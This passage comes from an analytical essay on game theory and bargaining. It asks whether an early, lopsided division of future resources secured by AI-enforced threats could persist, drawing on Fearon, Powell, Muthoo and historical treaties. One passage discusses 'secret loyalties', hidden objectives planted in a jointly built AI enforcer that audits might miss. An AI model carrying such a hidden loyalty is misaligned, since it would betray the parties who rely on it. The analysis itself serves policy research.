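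Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks more advanced technology could make the advantage permanent, plausibly once people settle other star systems. An attacker would have to move its forces across many light years, and the defender would probably see them coming well in advance. The attacker would know only where its targets had been years earlier, and the defender could keep moving them at random. The defender could also surround its system with dust, because hitting even a speck at close to the speed of light causes a powerful explosion. As a last resort, it might threaten to destroy its own resources, leaving the attacker nothing to gain. MacAskill considers it more likely than not that star systems favour defenders, but isn't confident.

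Beren Millidge reaches a similar conclusion about wars between galaxies in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025). Millidge assumes that both sides are equally capable and equally paranoid, and that nothing travels faster than light. A and B might not be equally capable after an 89–11 split, so the conclusion may not apply to them.

Settlement could begin soon after AGI. MacAskill estimates that within minutes or hours the sun produces enough energy to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. If the first to arrive can keep what they settle, a temporary lead when settlement begins could decide who owns most of these star systems. Owners might still trade systems or give them away, but the eventual division would depend heavily on the initial one. MacAskill doesn't count frozen ownership as lock-in by itself,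 because ideas could still spread between systems and change how owners use them.

Strong defences also limit what A can demand, because B would keep more after a fight. A would do best if B were vulnerable when A made its demand and both were secure afterwards. This might happen if they divided star systems before anyone had fortified them.

It might also happen if A could destroy what it couldn't capture. MacAskill points out that nuclear weapons favour defenders, even though they destroy instead of protecting, because even a much stronger country doesn't want to be hit by them. If A can threaten to destroy B's units, it can demand some of them without invading. But B may be able to do the same to A, which has 89 units to lose. So even if defence-dominance makes conquest unprofitable, it doesn't prevent further threats.

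### Using short-term power to secure more

A doesn't need to start with a permanent way to enforce the split. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders are very likely to keep power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this achieving "lock-in escape velocity".

Longer and longer periods aren't enough by themselves, though. If the leaders had a 90% chance of getting through each period, they would have a 35% chance of getting through ten of them, which would take 10,230 years. Their chance of lasting forever would be zero. If their risk of failure instead halved with each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they would have about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

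MacAskill gives the general condition in terms of a hazard rate $h(t)$, which here is the risk per year of losing power at time $t$, given that the leaders still have it. Their chance of keeping power until time $t$ is

$$S(t) = e^{-\int_0^t h(s)\,ds}$$

A division has some chance of lasting forever only if the integral of its yearly risk of ending stays finite as the number of years, $t$, grows. The yearly risk therefore eventually has to fall faster than $1/t$. If each period is twice as long as the last but just as risky, the yearly risk falls only about as fast as $1/t$, which is too slow.

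The risk could fall quickly. MacAskill expects technological upheavals to become rarer as society gets closer to discovering nearly everything it can, and he expects better forecasting to help leaders avoid many mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues add that leaders wouldn't have to commit all the resources for stability, develop all the technology or decide exactly what to make permanent at the beginning. AGI could also bring so much upheaval in a single year that human leaders would need more stable institutions just to protect themselves during their own lifetimes. Once they had those institutions, making them last much longer might take few extra resources.

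A's larger share would help it do this. If A and B each spent 5% of their units on security, A would spend about eight times as much as B. But unlike a world government, A would face B and other powers that were also trying to secure their futures. Some of A's yearly risk would come from them, and spending more on security might not reduce that risk if they responded by spending more too.

MacAskill's other example starts in a world with many powers, but it also relies on one country coming out ahead. The founders of the United States wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. MacAskill thinks they could last for an extremely long time if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and the world then has AGI-enforced institutions based on them.

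### Enforcing terms without a higher authority

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that agents may face extreme pressure to defect when the stakes are high, even if they are reliable from day to day. Forethought's 2026 essay raises a similar concern about great powers that agree to share future resources. Damage to a country's reputation won't deter it from breaking a deal if doing so would let it take nearly everything.

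In the essay's main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of getting 10,000 units and a 50% chance of getting 1. Both care about the order of magnitude of what they get, so each considers the gamble only as good as a guaranteed 100 units. A deal that gives each 5,000 is far better for both. B gains much less from its bargain with A, which gives it 11 units instead of the 10 it would have after a fight.

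The essay considers three ways to enforce a deal, apart from limiting how long it runs or which resources it covers. One is for the parties to keep roughly the agreed balance of power as they grow, and to retaliate against small breaches. This works only if each can observe the other's capabilities, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future to pass up a quick gain. The arms control treaties SALT and START relied on satellites and inspections for verification. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences so that both sides would stay vulnerable and have less to gain from an attack.

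It takes far more patience to respect a harsh split than an equal one. Suppose the resource yields 100 units every year and B gets 11 of them. B can cheat once to gain another 20, after which A will retaliate and leave it with 10 a year. If B values next year's units at a fraction $d$ of this year's, it respects the split only if

$$\frac{11}{1-d} \ge 31 + \frac{10d}{1-d}$$

This requires $d$ to be at least 0.95. With an equal split and the same temptation and punishment, 0.33 would be enough. Under the harsh split, B would lose only 1 unit a year to retaliation, so the threat barely deters it. If A left B 20 units a year instead of 11, B would respect the split as long as $d$ was at least 0.67.

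An AI system might well be that patient. But if B thought the arrangement had a 10% chance each year of collapsing and leaving it with nothing, it would value a unit next year at no more than 0.9 units now, and would cheat.

Forethought worries that a party could secretly build up the technology it needed for a decisive advantage, and that the other side might notice too late to retaliate. The essay suggests that each side could keep some way to disable the other's capabilities by sacrificing its own. That would be risky for A, since B could use the same ability to make its own demand.

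The parties could also hand the decision to retaliate to AI systems that would do so even when it no longer made sense. The essay compares this to the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, a system for nuclear retaliation, but an AI version could match its response to the size of the breach. Each party could also install a system that would damage its own side if that side broke the deal. Each would have to inspect the other's systems, and the method fails if they can't tell what those systems do. For example, B might show A a device that appears to punish cheating but has been disabled.

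A already has controls that bind it to fight if B refuses its demand, and could extend them to cover later breaches. A would still have to detect those breaches. Getting B to install a device that punishes B would be harder. B might agree in order to avoid a fight and then build a fake device.

An honest B would be taking a risk too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that others can exploit an agent that commits to an inflexible cooperative policy, and gives the example of Red Lobster, whose "Endless Shrimp" deal was partly blamed for the restaurant chain's bankruptcy. If B's device punished every act of resistance, A could come back for the remaining 11 units. B would therefore want the device to switch off if A broke the terms, but then someone would have to decide whether A had broken them.

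An enforcer that the parties built together could make that decision. Forethought imagines the United States and China creating an impartial military, strong enough to deter both and controlled by AI systems whose job is to uphold the deal. In the past, such a force would have been too tempting to capture, because whoever controlled it could dominate everyone else. Forethought thinks AI controllers might be much harder to capture if the parties designed them together and could verify their motives. The parties could also merge some of their functions, as European countries did with trade policy and currency, or develop the most advanced AI jointly, so that each had more to lose from a conflict.

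A party that couldn't capture the finished enforcer might try to corrupt its design. *Here Are The Pathways* discusses secret loyalties, which are hidden objectives that make an AI system favour a particular party, and recommends audits to find them. Both A and B would be tempted to plant a secret loyalty. If the audits missed it, the enforcer could hand everything to one side.

Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work for such a high-stakes deal, but is more hopeful than not, partly because the parties could combine several methods.

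### When the loser never wanted the deal

The essay proposes these methods for deals that both parties want. Inspections are much easier then, because each party lets the other see its facilities in order to see the other's. But B accepted 11 units only because A had bound itself to fight, so B may not want to help A keep the other 89.

B might still help if enforcement also protected what it had left. Suppose that without enforcement, B would eventually either recover an equal split or lose everything. It would prefer a guaranteed 11 units only if its chance of recovering was below 22%. If A had left it with 30 units, it would prefer the guarantee as long as that chance was below 60%. A is therefore more likely to get B's cooperation if it takes less.

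A could include inspections in its original demand, so that B had to either accept 11 units and permanent inspectors or fight. B would agree if that still seemed better than fighting. But B would know its own facilities better than the inspectors did, and would have years to find ways to evade them. The inspections would also have to catch a secret build-up before B could win a fight.

An impartial court or AI arbiter might refuse to enforce the split. Courts can already release people from contracts signed under duress, and Forethought suggests allowing more grounds for cancelling early deals about future resources. A would therefore want an enforcer that ignored how the split came about. B would have little reason to help build such an enforcer unless it expected to do even worse without it.

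If A cares about the long run, it might do better to demand less than the most B would accept. Suppose, for illustration, that an 89–11 split has a 40% chance of lasting, a 70–30 split has an 80% chance, and A ends up with 10 units if either breaks down. A would average about 42 units by demanding 89 and 58 by demanding 70. On these assumptions, A should demand 70, which is less than it could get at first but still more than twice B's share.

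## Whether the parties would renegotiate

A division can also end peacefully, if A and B both come to prefer a different one. Premise 4 rules that out too. The likelihood of renegotiation depends on whether B has already given in. If B refuses the demand for 89 units and they fight, each ends up with 10 of the 100 units and the other 80 are wasted, so many settlements would be better for both. Once B has handed over the 89 units, nothing is being wasted, so B can gain only what A gives up.

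### If B refuses

Suppose B turns down A's demand and offers an equal split instead. Fighting would bring A 10 units and settling would bring it 50, so A gains 40 by backing down. Its commitment holds only if its revocation cost, meaning what it loses by backing down, is more than 40. The loss might be a forfeited bet, a damaged reputation or the expense of rebuilding its controls. If the loss is only 30, A will settle. If B knows this, it has no reason to accept 11 units.

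A cost above 40 still doesn't guarantee A the full 89. If the cost is 60, A will accept any offer above 70, because it would then keep more than the 10 it gets from fighting. So if B can make one last offer before the fight, it can offer slightly more than 70 and keep almost 30. B has to accept 11 only if A's revocation cost is at least 79. (If A and B had agreed to simulate their fights, a safe Pareto improvement, a clash might already bring A 50 on average, and an equal split wouldn't tempt it to back down at all.)

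Backing down a long way may also cost more than backing down a little. Say A loses $k$ units for every unit by which it falls short of 89. It then accepts an offer of $s$ if

$$s - k(89 - s) > 10$$

At $k = 1$, B can buy A off with about 50 units. At $k = 3$ it needs about 69, and at $k = 10$ about 82.

Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, studied penalties like these when both sides face them. Each party announces the share it wants and can later accept less, but incurs a penalty for doing so. The Nash bargaining solution, with those penalties included, then determines the division. Under certain assumptions there is a single equilibrium, in which a party's share rises with its penalty for conceding one more unit. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of a minority government in a strong democracy, which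 voters would punish heavily for breaking its word. That government can expect a better deal than an unelected one that can back down with almost no penalty. But if both sides would face heavy penalties, they risk a stalemate.

How serious that risk is depends on what the parties know when they choose their demands. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, analysed a version in which each side knows both costs from the start and gets nothing if neither concedes. The parties then choose demands that exactly fit together. If A loses $k_A$ for each unit it concedes and B loses $k_B$, the possible divisions satisfy

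$$\frac{k_B}{1+k_A} \le \frac{\text{B's share}}{\text{A's share}} \le \frac{1+k_B}{k_A}$$

| A's cost per unit conceded | B's cost per unit conceded | A's share of 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33 to 67 |
| 10 | 10 | 48 to 52 |
| 10 | 1 | 83 to 92 |

So A gets around 89 units only if backing down is much harder for A than for B. If it is equally hard for both, the division is close to equal. A greedy demand makes the other side more likely to hold firm, as it does when revocation costs are uncertain.

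A later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023), models parties who can make new demands when their demands clash. If they never stick to a plan that both would rather replace, they agree immediately. As the penalties for conceding become extremely large, the model predicts a single division, which depends on how patient the parties are and on the ratio of their penalties. This is reassuring about commitments that last for one round of talks. But A's rebuilt controls are meant to be permanent, and a B that bound itself without knowing about them couldn't return later with a softer demand.

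### Commitments that harden over time

Most commitments are easy to abandon at first. A government can drop a weapons programme more easily in its first month than in its tenth year. Caruana and Einav model this in *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*. Each party announces what it intends to do and must take a final action by a deadline. Until then, it can change its plan as often as it likes, but the penalty for changing grows over time. Close to the deadline, the penalty is larger than anything a party could gain by changing.

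When the model is applied to A and B, the party with less to gain from backing down has the advantage. Suppose each can demand 80 units or give way and take 20. If both hold firm, they fight, and A ends up with 15 units and B with 10. Giving way instead of fighting would gain A 5 units and B 10. Once changing course costs more than 5 units, A will no longer give way, but B still would until the cost reaches 10. B foresees this, so it gives way at the start.

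It doesn't matter who announced a demand first. Caruana and Einav proved that with two parties, the order and timing of moves almost never affect the result, as long as both can revise their plans often enough. In their business example, Boeing and Airbus both put resources into developing a superjumbo, and Boeing eventually backed off. Boeing had less reason to continue because the new aircraft would have competed most directly with its own 747.

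If AI systems' commitments harden gradually like this, speed matters less than the second premise of the argument suggests, and the ability to survive a fight matters more. But a machine that can make its demand irrevocable in a second doesn't have to wait for its commitment to harden. The result about timing also fails for many games with three or more parties, where who moves next can matter a great deal.

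### Contracts that the parties can rewrite

A could also raise its revocation cost by making a contract with an outsider, E. Suppose A promises to pay E 60 units if it ever settles for less than 89. While the contract stands, A does better by fighting than by accepting an equal split. But if B refuses to concede 89, A and E both gain by renegotiating. If A fights, it gets 10 units and E gets nothing. If E accepts 20 units to cancel the contract, A can settle for 50 and keep 30. B will therefore refuse if it foresees this. The actual revocation cost is whatever E charges to release A, which will be less than 40 because A gains only 40 by settling for 50 instead of fighting.

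Schelling's house buyer had the same weakness, and economists have since studied it formally. *Commitment through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) considers a firm that wants to keep competitors out of its market. The firm promises its workers large severance payments, so that it would be reluctant to cut jobs or output if a competitor arrived. But once a competitor has entered for good, the firm and its workers both gain by dropping the severance terms and cutting output, so the contract doesn't deter competitors if the firm and its workers both know all the relevant facts.

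The contract can work if the firm or its workers have private information, because that makes it harder for them to agree on new terms. The same could happen with A and E. Suppose E thinks there is an 80% chance that A would salvage 10 units from a fight and a 20% chance that it would salvage 40. A release is worth 40 units to A in the first case and 10 in the second. E earns about 32 units on average by charging just under 40, compared with 10 by charging a price that A would always pay. E therefore charges the high price, and A fights instead of paying if it would salvage 40 units. If B knows no more than E, it faces a 20% chance that the threat is real. By the earlier formula, A can then demand up to 58 units.

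B may not be able to see the contract. An owner could show B an AI system with instructions never to accept less than 89, and privately replace those instructions an hour later. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether contracts that outsiders can't observe could still bind the people who negotiate under them. The answer is no if the owner and the negotiator want the same things, and everyone knows that some contract would get the negotiator to do its job. When those conditions fail, as Katz thought they typically do, a contract written to get the negotiator to do its job may also make it stubborn. For example, an owner who can't tell whether its AI system is working hard might reward it only for the share it wins. B could then expect a tough opponent without seeing the contract, because B knows why the owner would want such a contract.

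Public announcements may have some effect even if everyone knows the parties can secretly rewrite their contracts. Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), in *Competing Vertical Structures*, found that whether they do depends partly on whether tougher behaviour by one side's agent makes the other side's agent want to be tougher too, and partly on how the other agent's actions affect the owner directly.

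Courts generally won't enforce a clause that forbids renegotiation. Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026), in *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, cite a 1919 judgment in which Justice Cardozo wrote that "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." They propose a contract that makes renegotiation unattractive without forbidding it.

Their main case is an employer who pays a worker according to results, so that the worker makes an effort. After the effort is made, both would prefer a steady wage, since the worker dislikes risk. A worker who expects that change has little reason to try hard. Under the proposed contract, a worker who receives an offer of new terms can report it privately. A coin toss then either improves or worsens the original terms, and only the worker sees the result. The worker accepts the employer's offer only if the original terms got worse. The employer would therefore lose by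 making the offer, and so doesn't make it.

Attar and colleagues wrote a working version as a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, and extended the idea to other kinds of renegotiation. If A and E could adapt it to threats, A might get a binding commitment from E without a court. This would make the argument's second premise more plausible, but it would also make blind clashes worse, because neither side could end one by offering the other something in return.

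A's rebuilt controls may not be safer than a contract, even though they don't depend on an outsider's consent, because A's owner may be in much the same position as E. If the owner has kept a copy of the old system and can reinstall it for 5 units, A's revocation cost is effectively 5, whatever its current code would do.

### After B has yielded

*Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (Fulghieri and Nagarajan, 1992) contrasts contracts, which firms can undo when it suits everyone involved, with commitments made through physical investment. Handing over the units is more like the investment. Once A has them, it no longer needs a credible threat to prevent renegotiation, because it has no reason to agree if B proposes a fairer split.

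A may need the threat again if B still owes payments. Suppose B misses one, and punishing B would leave both sides worse off than a compromise. They are then back where they were when B first refused, and A's revocation cost matters again. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) describes a teacher with a similar problem, who announces a test for Tuesday so that the pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, and everyone would be happy to cancel the test. But if the pupils expect it to be cancelled, they may not study at all.

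If B has already paid everything, the parties will reopen the division only if they can find a change that benefits both. Dewatripont and Maskin name two general reasons people want to rewrite a contract: they have learned something new, or they have done something they can't undo. New information doesn't always help B. If the units turn out to be worth ten times what everyone thought, B will regret the deal more, but A will be even less willing to change it. Learning that some of A's units are more useful to B than to A would help, because it would give them something to trade.

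Suppose 5 of B's 11 units lie next to A's factories, where each is worth 2 to A but only 1 to B. Every other unit is worth 1 to whoever holds it. Both would gain if A gave B 7 of its own units for those 5.

| | Value of A's holdings | Value of B's holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trade | 89 | 11 |
| After the trade | 92 | 13 |

B has gained 2 and A has gained 3. The parties have changed who owns 12 of the 100 units, but A is further ahead than before.

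Growth can leave the gap in place too. Suppose A and B can create 20 more units by working together, but must first agree how to share them. Muthoo's introduction explains that a party's bargaining power depends partly on its "inside option", which is what it gets while the disagreement lasts. A would keep its 89 units during the disagreement and B its 11, so they would be bargaining over only the new 20. If they are equally patient, they might take 10 each and end up with 99 and 21. Muthoo also notes that poorer parties tend to be more impatient and so get worse deals. If B settled for 5 of the 20, it would have 16 units to A's 104.

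Even if A and B always split new units equally, B's share would rise only slowly. The total would have to reach 390 units before B held 40% of it, and A would still have 78 more units than B.

A might also give B some units to avoid having to guard the rest. If A must use 10 units to keep B from taking anything back, it has only 79 left. If A instead gave B 6 units in return for a reliable promise to leave the rest alone, A would have 83 and B would have 17. But rewarding B for good behaviour gives it a reason to seem dangerous. B might even commit itself to causing trouble until A gives it more, and A would then have to decide whether to yield to a commitment already in place.

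Changes in what the parties want could matter more. If A's owners found that they had little use for more than 60 units, they might trade the other 29 to B for fairly little work. They might also come to care about B and give it some units.

The largest changes could come from trades over events that haven't happened yet. Forethought gives the example of Ava and Ben, who each expect to have 50 units whatever happens. Ava thinks units would do 100 times as much good in one possible future, which has a 10% chance of happening, as in the other. Ben values units equally in both. Ben sells Ava all 50 of his units in the unlikely future for 6 of hers in the likely one. The number of units he can expect on average rises from 50 to 50.4, and the expected value of Ava's units, by her own values, nearly doubles.

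If B had Ava's values and A had Ben's, B would offer 10 of its 11 units in the likely future for all 89 of A's in the unlikely one. A's average holding would rise from 89 to 89.1 units. B would have a 90% chance of keeping only 1 unit and a 10% chance of owning all 100, a gamble B would value more than eight times as much as the original split.

So a lopsided division can itself give the parties a way to undo it, at least in some futures. But A would have to care only about its average and not mind the risk of losing everything. It would also have to hand over all its units if the unlikely future arrived, and B might find that promise very hard to enforce.

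### Agreements that expire

The parties could decide at the outset to reopen the division later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be. Forethought thinks this arguably made the treaty possible. A and B could similarly divide only the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years, and promise to negotiate over the rest towards the end of that period.

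MacAskill recommends temporary commitments more generally in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. He argues that because AI systems might enforce an agreement indefinitely, major new laws and institutions should lapse after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless people renew them. The period could also depend on how much computation people and machines have done, which would make sense if AI systems could fit a century of thinking into a few months. MacAskill finds the idea especially attractive for questions that nobody yet knows enough to decide well, such as how to use resources in space or which rights to give AI systems.

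Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, because one generation has no right to bind the next. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements and began negotiating permanent ones after five years. The permanent agreements took effect four years later. MacAskill notes that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

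If the terms expired after B had become resistant, A would need a new threat to get another 89 units, and B could deter it. A would therefore prefer permanent terms, but it might accept temporary ones if B would otherwise fight.

Forethought, though, raises the serious objection that the new terms will probably favour whichever party is stronger when the agreement expires. Both parties can foresee this, so they may race to be the stronger one, and the original agreement could collapse before it expires.

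The race could waste a lot. Suppose a resource yields 100 units in each of two periods. A and B share the first 100 equally, but whoever is stronger when the agreement expires will get 89 of the second 100, and the other will get 11. Each can spend units on becoming stronger, and its chance of ending up stronger equals its share of their combined spending. Each does best to spend 19.5 units if the other does the same. After subtracting this spending, each averages 30.5 units from the second period, compared with 50 under a permanent equal split.

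If they instead divided the first 100 units with 89 for A and 11 for B, B would do best to spend all 11 on the race and A about 18. B would have a 38% chance of coming out stronger. After subtracting what each spent, B would average about 29 units from the second period and A about 41. So B would much rather race than accept 11 units again, while A would lose more than half of what permanent terms would have given it in that period.

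A could avoid most of this by offering a review instead of an expiry date. B can force a new negotiation under an expiry date by refusing to renew, because the old terms lapse unless both parties renew them. Under a review, the old terms continue unless both agree to change them, so A can listen to B's case and still keep its 89 units.

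## Whether stronger parties would overturn the division later

Even if A and B both keep their bargain, a third party who never agreed to it could overturn it. Suppose A and B hold 85 of 100 units between them, and a third party, C, holds the other 15. C then becomes much stronger. The argument's fifth premise requires that C, and anyone who comes after C, leave the division in place.

### What a stronger party will accept

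Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, models war as a gamble that costs something to enter. The winner gets everything in dispute. If C would win with probability $p$, and fighting would cost it the equivalent of a fraction $c$ of the whole, a war is worth $p - c$ to it on average. C will therefore put up with a share $s$ only if

$$s \ge p - c$$

While C is weak, with $p = 0.15$ and $c = 0.1$, a war is worth only 5 units to it, so it accepts its 15 units. If new technology raises $p$ to 0.7, a war becomes worth 60 units, and C will accept no less than that.

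A and B could still hold C to 15 units if they could raise C's losses from fighting from 0.1 to 0.55, and strong defences would help them do this. They could also threaten to wreck the prize, but they would have to be able to destroy about 64% of it before they lost.

Even if they can do neither, there may be no war. Suppose fighting would also cost A and B 10 units. With a 30% chance of winning, A and B would average 20 units from a war, so both sides would prefer any division that gives C between 60 and 80 to fighting. Fearon proves that a range like this exists whenever war is costly, both sides know the odds, neither side enjoys risk, and they can divide the prize finely enough. C could then get its larger share by demanding it, without a war.

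Early commitments still matter within that range. If A and B bind themselves first to concede no more than 60 units, C does best to take 60. If C binds itself first to demand 80, A and B do best to keep 20. But no commitment by A and B can hold C to 15 units when C would rather fight than accept that share.

A and B may not know how strong C has become. Suppose they think C is equally likely to have a 70% or a 40% chance of winning, and that a C with a 40% chance would settle for 30 units. If they offer 60, C accepts whether it is weak or strong, and they keep 40. If they offer 30, they keep 70 if C is weak, but a strong C fights and leaves them with 20 on average. The low offer is worth 45 on average across the two cases, so they make it and run a 50% risk of war. As Fearon explains, C can't solve this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak C would have reason to announce the same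 thing.

The first bargain also affects whether B will help A. If A and B split their 85 units in the old 89–11 proportion, A has about 76 and B about 9. C could then double B's holdings by giving it only 9 units, in return for B's help or just its neutrality in the war. If A and B had split the units equally, C would have to give B more than 42 to double its holdings.

How much C demands also depends on its attitude to risk. The condition $s \ge p - c$ assumes that C values every unit equally, as an AI system built to gain as many units as possible might. A more cautious C would leave more of an old division in place. In Forethought's example, the United States and China are cautious enough that either would accept an even split unless its chance of taking nearly everything exceeded about 92%.

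### Promises that a rising party can't keep

A and B may foresee C's rise. Suppose the resource yields 100 units a year, and a war would do each side lasting damage worth 10 units a year. While C has only a 15% chance of winning, attacking it is worth 75 units a year on average to A and B. If they wait until C's chance is 70%, they can expect to keep at most 40 units a year.

C would like to prevent the attack by promising never to ask for more than 15 units. But it will have every reason to break that promise once it is stronger, and nobody can make C keep it. So A and B attack, although both sides understand each other perfectly. They want to avoid the terms they would have to accept in peacetime, and Fearon points out that this can lead them to attack even if they don't expect C ever to invade them.

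Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that several kinds of war have this structure. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. For parties that care a great deal about the future, the condition in this example is roughly

$$p_{\text{later}} - p_{\text{now}} > c_C + c_{AB}$$

where $c_C$ and $c_{AB}$ are the costs of war to C and to the incumbents. The left side is 0.55 and the right side 0.2, so A and B attack. If a war would cost each side 30 units a year, the right side would be 0.6, and they could do better by waiting and making concessions.

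Fearon sees some of this in the origins of the First World War. German leaders worried that Russia's army was becoming too strong. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth making. Fearon thinks this fear of Russia's growing strength made Germany more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the war by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the same reasoning to the period before one state builds superintelligence and concludes that the risk of a pre-emptive war is significant.

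An early war could therefore save the first division. If A and B win, C can't overturn it. But they would have a 15% chance of losing everything, and B might not want to take that risk to protect a division that gives it so little.

A and B could instead arm themselves so heavily that C never finds a war worthwhile. Peace then brings them 85 units a year, minus what they spend on arms. An early war is worth 75, so peace is better only if the arms cost less than 10 units a year. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that, although the United States could deter the Soviet Union, the cost of doing so indefinitely might itself "drive us to war".

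C does best to avoid a fight until it is stronger. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that Fearon's and Powell's models imply rising powers don't start wars, but they give Germany and Japan in the Second World War as cases where weak but rising states did. A rising C could also make itself safer by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack it.

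If A and B make concessions, each one may make C stronger. Powell describes a later result of Fearon's in which one party makes a long series of demands, each just small enough that the other side doesn't fight. As long as small concessions change the balance of power only slightly, there is never a war, but the original division gradually disappears.

War becomes likely if one concession greatly shifts the balance of power, as handing over a mountain pass might. Powell calculates that if a war would destroy a fraction $d$ of the resource, war is certain only if the concession raises C's chance of winning by at least $d/(1-d)$. If a war would destroy 20%, the concession would have to raise C's chance by at least 25 percentage points. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it didn't trust Stalin not to use them to press for more, and the two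 countries went to war.

### What growth can undo

A weaker party can also catch up without taking anything from anyone. Suppose A and B start with 80 and 20 units and can both expand into unclaimed resources. A grows by 10% a period and B by 20%. They draw level after $n$ periods, where

$$80 \times 1.1^n = 20 \times 1.2^n$$

This gives an $n$ of about 16, by which time each has nearly 370 units. From an 89–11 split, it would take about 24 periods.

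B can do this only while there is something left to claim. The table shows what happens if A and B grow at these rates until they have claimed everything.

| Units in existence | Periods until A and B have claimed them all | Final split |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 80–20 |
| 200 | 6 | 70–30 |
| 500 | 13 | 56–44 |
| 740 | 16 | 50–50 |

If the total were fixed at 100 units, B could reach 50 only by getting 30 of them from A. B could still learn to produce more with its 20 units, and its output might catch up with A's for a while. But once both have the best physically possible technology, output depends on how much of the resource each holds, and A again produces four times as much as B. So faster growth undoes an early division of factories or money more easily than an early division of all the matter and energy within reach.

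B also needs a reason to grow faster than A. The usual one is that copying a technology is easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for much of the last century. But poorer countries don't always catch up. Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth* reports that Britain's income per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today.

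A newcomer with very fast-growing machinery could overtake everyone much sooner. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a company that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and owns \$1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world owns about \$400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would have \$512 trillion after nine months. The essay treats growth this fast as unlikely immediately after AGI and estimates a doubling time of about a year. A later note adds that faster growth looks more plausible once AI has also greatly improved its own software.

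### A target that gives in twice

If B gives in to A because A's threat is already in place, it will also give in to anyone who later makes a worse threat.

Suppose B has agreed to hand over 89 of its 100 units to A but hasn't done so yet. A has bound itself to fight if B doesn't hand them over, and the fight would leave B with a tenth of whatever it holds. C now binds itself to destroy everything B has left unless B hands over 85 units to C. B doesn't have enough units to meet both demands.

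| What B does | Who fights B | What B ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Pays A 89 units | C | Nothing |
| Pays C 85 units | A | 1.5 units |
| Pays neither | Both | Nothing |

B, a causal system, pays C even though this means defying A. A committed first and its threat is real, but it gets no payment and has to fight a war. When A and D made equally bad threats against B, neither threat had any effect. C's threat works because it is worse than A's.

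A could match C's threat, and C could then look for a worse one. A might also have demanded at the start that B rebuild itself to refuse everyone except A. This would protect A's claim against C if B could reliably tell them apart. But A would have to leave a weakness in B for its own use, and a rival that learned how it worked might be able to use it too.

The simpler remedy is for A to collect all 89 units at once and hold them itself. C can then take at most 11 units from B and has to threaten A to get the rest.

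That protects A only if A is a harder target than B was, and committing first doesn't make it one. If A is also a causal agent, and a fight with C would leave it with 9 units, C can take almost 80 of its 89. If A's defences would let it keep 60 units after a fight, C can take no more than 29. A could also have made itself resistant to threats before C committed, just as B might have done before A committed.

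Suppose instead that each new committer takes nine tenths of what the last one holds. A takes 89 units from B, and C then takes about 80 of them from A. That leaves A with 8.9, less than the 11 that B kept. If a fourth party, E, arrives, it takes about 72 units from C. The largest share goes to the last party that can make such a threat, and committing early gives A no lasting advantage.

Causal agents may therefore make an early division easier to create but harder to keep. A's gains are safest if defence becomes much easier than attack soon after the bargain, or if the newcomers are few and weak.

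### The division of 1494

Spain and Portugal tried something similar in 1494, two years after Columbus first crossed the Atlantic. The Treaty of Tordesillas drew a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde islands and gave Spain newly found lands to the west of it and Portugal those to the east. Pope Julius II confirmed the treaty in 1506, but no other European power had agreed to it, and nobody had asked the people who already lived in those lands.

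Other powers ignored the line as soon as they could afford to send ships. John Cabot explored the coast of North America for England in 1497. Francis I of France reportedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that left the French out. In the 17th century the Dutch captured many of Portugal's trading posts in Asia, including Malacca in 1641, and held part of Brazil for 24 years. England took Jamaica from Spain in 1655.

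The treaty worked better between the two countries that had signed it. They disagreed about where the line ran on the far side of the world, and in 1529 Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats to give up its claim to the Moluccas, the islands that grew cloves. But Spain later colonised the Philippines, which lay on the Portuguese side, and settlers from Brazil moved far west of the original line. In 1750 the two countries abandoned the line and agreed to divide territory largely by what each occupied.

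Spain and Portugal often kept land they occupied early much longer than land they had only claimed. They ruled most of the mainland of Central and South America until the early 19th century, and most people there still speak Spanish or Portuguese. North of Mexico, the treaty gave Spain a claim, but Spain settled only a small part of the land, and France and England founded large colonies there. This fits the case of A and C, where A is much safer if it holds the 89 units than if B only owes them.

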